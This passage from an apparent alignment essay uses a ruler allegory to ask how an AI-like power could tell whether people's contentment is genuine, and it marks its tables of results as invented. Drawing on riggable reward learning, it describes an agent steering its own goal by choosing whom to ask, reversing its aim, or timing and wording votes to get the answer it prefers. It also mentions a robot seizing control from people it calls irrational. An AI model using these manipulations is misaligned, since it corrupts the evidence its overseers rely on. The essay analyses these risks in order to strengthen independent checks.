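If 75% of people in similar towns outside the ruler's control want to run their own schools, and far fewer do in the ruler's town, the ruler has probably affected what people want. But the outsiders may like running their schools only because they always have, so the difference doesn't show whose wants are distorted. The comparison would also miss anything both groups failed to notice. And if the ruler's subjects are more afraid to speak, they will seem to want less than the outsiders, so both groups should answer in a way that hides individual answers.

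Emigration could bias a comparison between the ruler's subjects and outsiders, even if the ruler left the outsiders' towns alone. If parents who disliked the ruler's schools moved away, the people who stayed would be unusually content and the outsiders unusually critical. A worldwide ruler might have no outsiders to compare with, but it could leave the schools and newspapers of some randomly chosen towns alone for a generation while still giving them medicine and clean water. However, those towns would know about the ruler, and many might depend on it, so they would not be completely free of its influence.

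### The tests together

Each test can detect some causes of silence and miss others. Complaints that were lost before they reached the ruler are the easiest to find, since people who have been complaining all along will usually say so when someone asks them through a different channel.

| Test | People haven't noticed what is wrong | People no longer want change | People are afraid or see no point | Someone is losing complaints |
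|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a real alternative | Rarely | Often, if the offer stays open | Yes, if they trust the offer | Yes |
| Ask what the declined option is worth | Rarely | Yes, unless their concerns have changed too | Rarely | Yes |
| Explain how the want formed | Sometimes | Yes, if the influence was hidden | No | Yes |
| Ask after people have tried both | Yes | Often, if half try them in each order | No | Yes |
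| Measure people's situation | Yes | Finds what they lack, not that they stopped wanting it | Finds what they lack, not the fear | Finds what they lack, not the lost complaint |
| Hide each answer | No | No | Yes, if they trust the secrecy | Yes |
| Compare with outsiders | Sometimes | Yes, if the groups are similar | Only if one compares open and hidden answers | Yes |

In the town, the invented results might look like this.

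| How the ruler finds out | Share who want the town to run its schools |
|---|---|
| Signatures on the petition | 0% |
| Asking people openly | 10% |
| Hiding each answer | 30% |
| Binding vote with the same budget | 35% |
| Asking after explaining how the news was biased | 40% |
| Asking after everyone has tried both kinds of school | 60% |
| Asking outsiders in similar towns | 75% |

About 20% of people had been hiding what they wanted. Another 5% wanted the schools back once they could have them, and 5% more did when they learned about the news stories. Trying both kinds of school changed the minds of a further 20%. Contentment is best supported among the 40% who still preferred the ruler's schools after all this. Perhaps some of them noticed that their children read slightly better there. The outsiders' 75% doesn't show that the ruler has misled these people, because the outsiders have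 never tried the ruler's schools.

Giving the schools back would therefore not solve all of the ruler's problems. The 20% who hid their views may also be afraid to criticise the hospital. The figures are also based on the assumption that no parents became fonder of the ruler's schools after trying the town's. Some may have, in which case more than 20% changed their minds.

### Whether anyone else can check

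A ruler that does all this carefully may know that most people in another town are content with its schools and still be unable to show this to anyone else, because a dishonest ruler would announce the same thing.

A test result of "content" is stronger evidence for the ruler than its announcement is for an outside observer who doubts that the ruler would report a bad result. Suppose the ruler's tests give the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the town is content. A result of "content" is then 19 times as likely if the town is content as if it isn't (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Now suppose the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the ruler would announce "content" whatever it found. For her, the probability of the announcement is 96% if the town is content (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) and 24% if it isn't (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2), so the likelihood ratio is only 4. If both had started with a 70% chance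 that the town was content, the ruler would now put it at 98% and she would put it at 90%.

A much cruder test that is right only 80% of the time also gives her a ratio of 4 if someone she trusts completely carries it out. So she can learn as much from a few honest people running a simple test as from the best tests a superintelligence could devise. If the two tests err independently, together they give her a ratio of 16, nearly as good as the ruler's own.

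The ruler may also have a reason to influence what it finds. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI agents that learn their goal while already acting on it. In its example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends, and becoming a banker is easier than becoming a doctor. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", she can get the easier goal by asking her mother. The paper calls this process riggable. If her parents agree but she doesn't know what they think, she will get the same answer whichever parent she asks, and the paper calls the process uninfluenceable.

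A ruler that decides when to hold the vote, which towns to ask and how to word the question can favor the answer it wants. If leaving the schools as they are is less work, it has a reason to ask when people are in a good mood and more likely to say they are content.

Checking that the results look right on average may not expose this. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to reverse its aim. It will still want white to win half the time and black half the time, but it will always want its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve. Similarly, a ruler could return the schools in as many towns as wanted them, but choose towns that didn't want them and would probably hand them back.

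Independent testers should choose the towns and the questions themselves, and the ruler shouldn't know their choices in advance. They should use their own paper and coins, and publish the results without the ruler's permission. They should also decide beforehand what would count as evidence of discontent. Otherwise the ruler could explain away any result by changing its assumptions about how people choose. If a town voted for its own schools, the ruler could say that people had voted irrationally and really wanted to keep the present ones. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot which served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from an irrational human. If nobody else could judge who was irrational, the robot could always find a reason to take control.

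Even independent testers will hear the same answers the ruler hears from people whose wants it has changed. The testers may also have grown up in the ruler's schools and may depend on it for housing and medicine. If the ruler's control is so complete that nobody can run a test without its help, then nobody else can properly check its claims, even if they are true.

### When a test changes the want

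A critic might say that these tests create the wants they seem to discover. Perhaps Ana had never thought about who should run the schools until the ruler offered her a vote and ten years of experiments. Kanwal and Tran's point that people often form preferences when asked about them seems to support this. If so, the townspeople were getting on with their lives until the ruler's tests made 60% of them want something new.

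The ruler can measure part of the effect that repeated surveys have on people's answers. It could hold all the surveys in some randomly chosen towns and only the last one in the others. If 60% of people in the first group want their own schools and 45% in the second do, the earlier surveys probably raised the figure by 15 points. The ruler could also let supporters of its schools make their case in some districts and supporters of town schools make theirs in others. If each district ends up agreeing with whoever spoke there, most people had no settled preference, and neither side can claim their support.

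But a change doesn't always mean the test has misled people. Someone who comes to want the town's schools because she has seen her daughter happy in one has learned something, just as the villagers in Andhra Pradesh learned that they could have clean water. If Ana changes her mind each time someone rewords the question, she hasn't learned much about schools. The ruler should worry more about changes like hers, which come from the wording of a question or the charm of whoever asks it and are usually easier to reverse.

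The critic's argument also applies to the silence that came before the tests. For thirty years the ruler had run the schools, edited the news and ignored the petition, all of which affected what people wanted. If asking people for their views makes their answers worthless as evidence, their silence after thirty years of not being asked is worthless too, and the ruler can't treat the blank petition as a record of what they wanted before anyone interfered.
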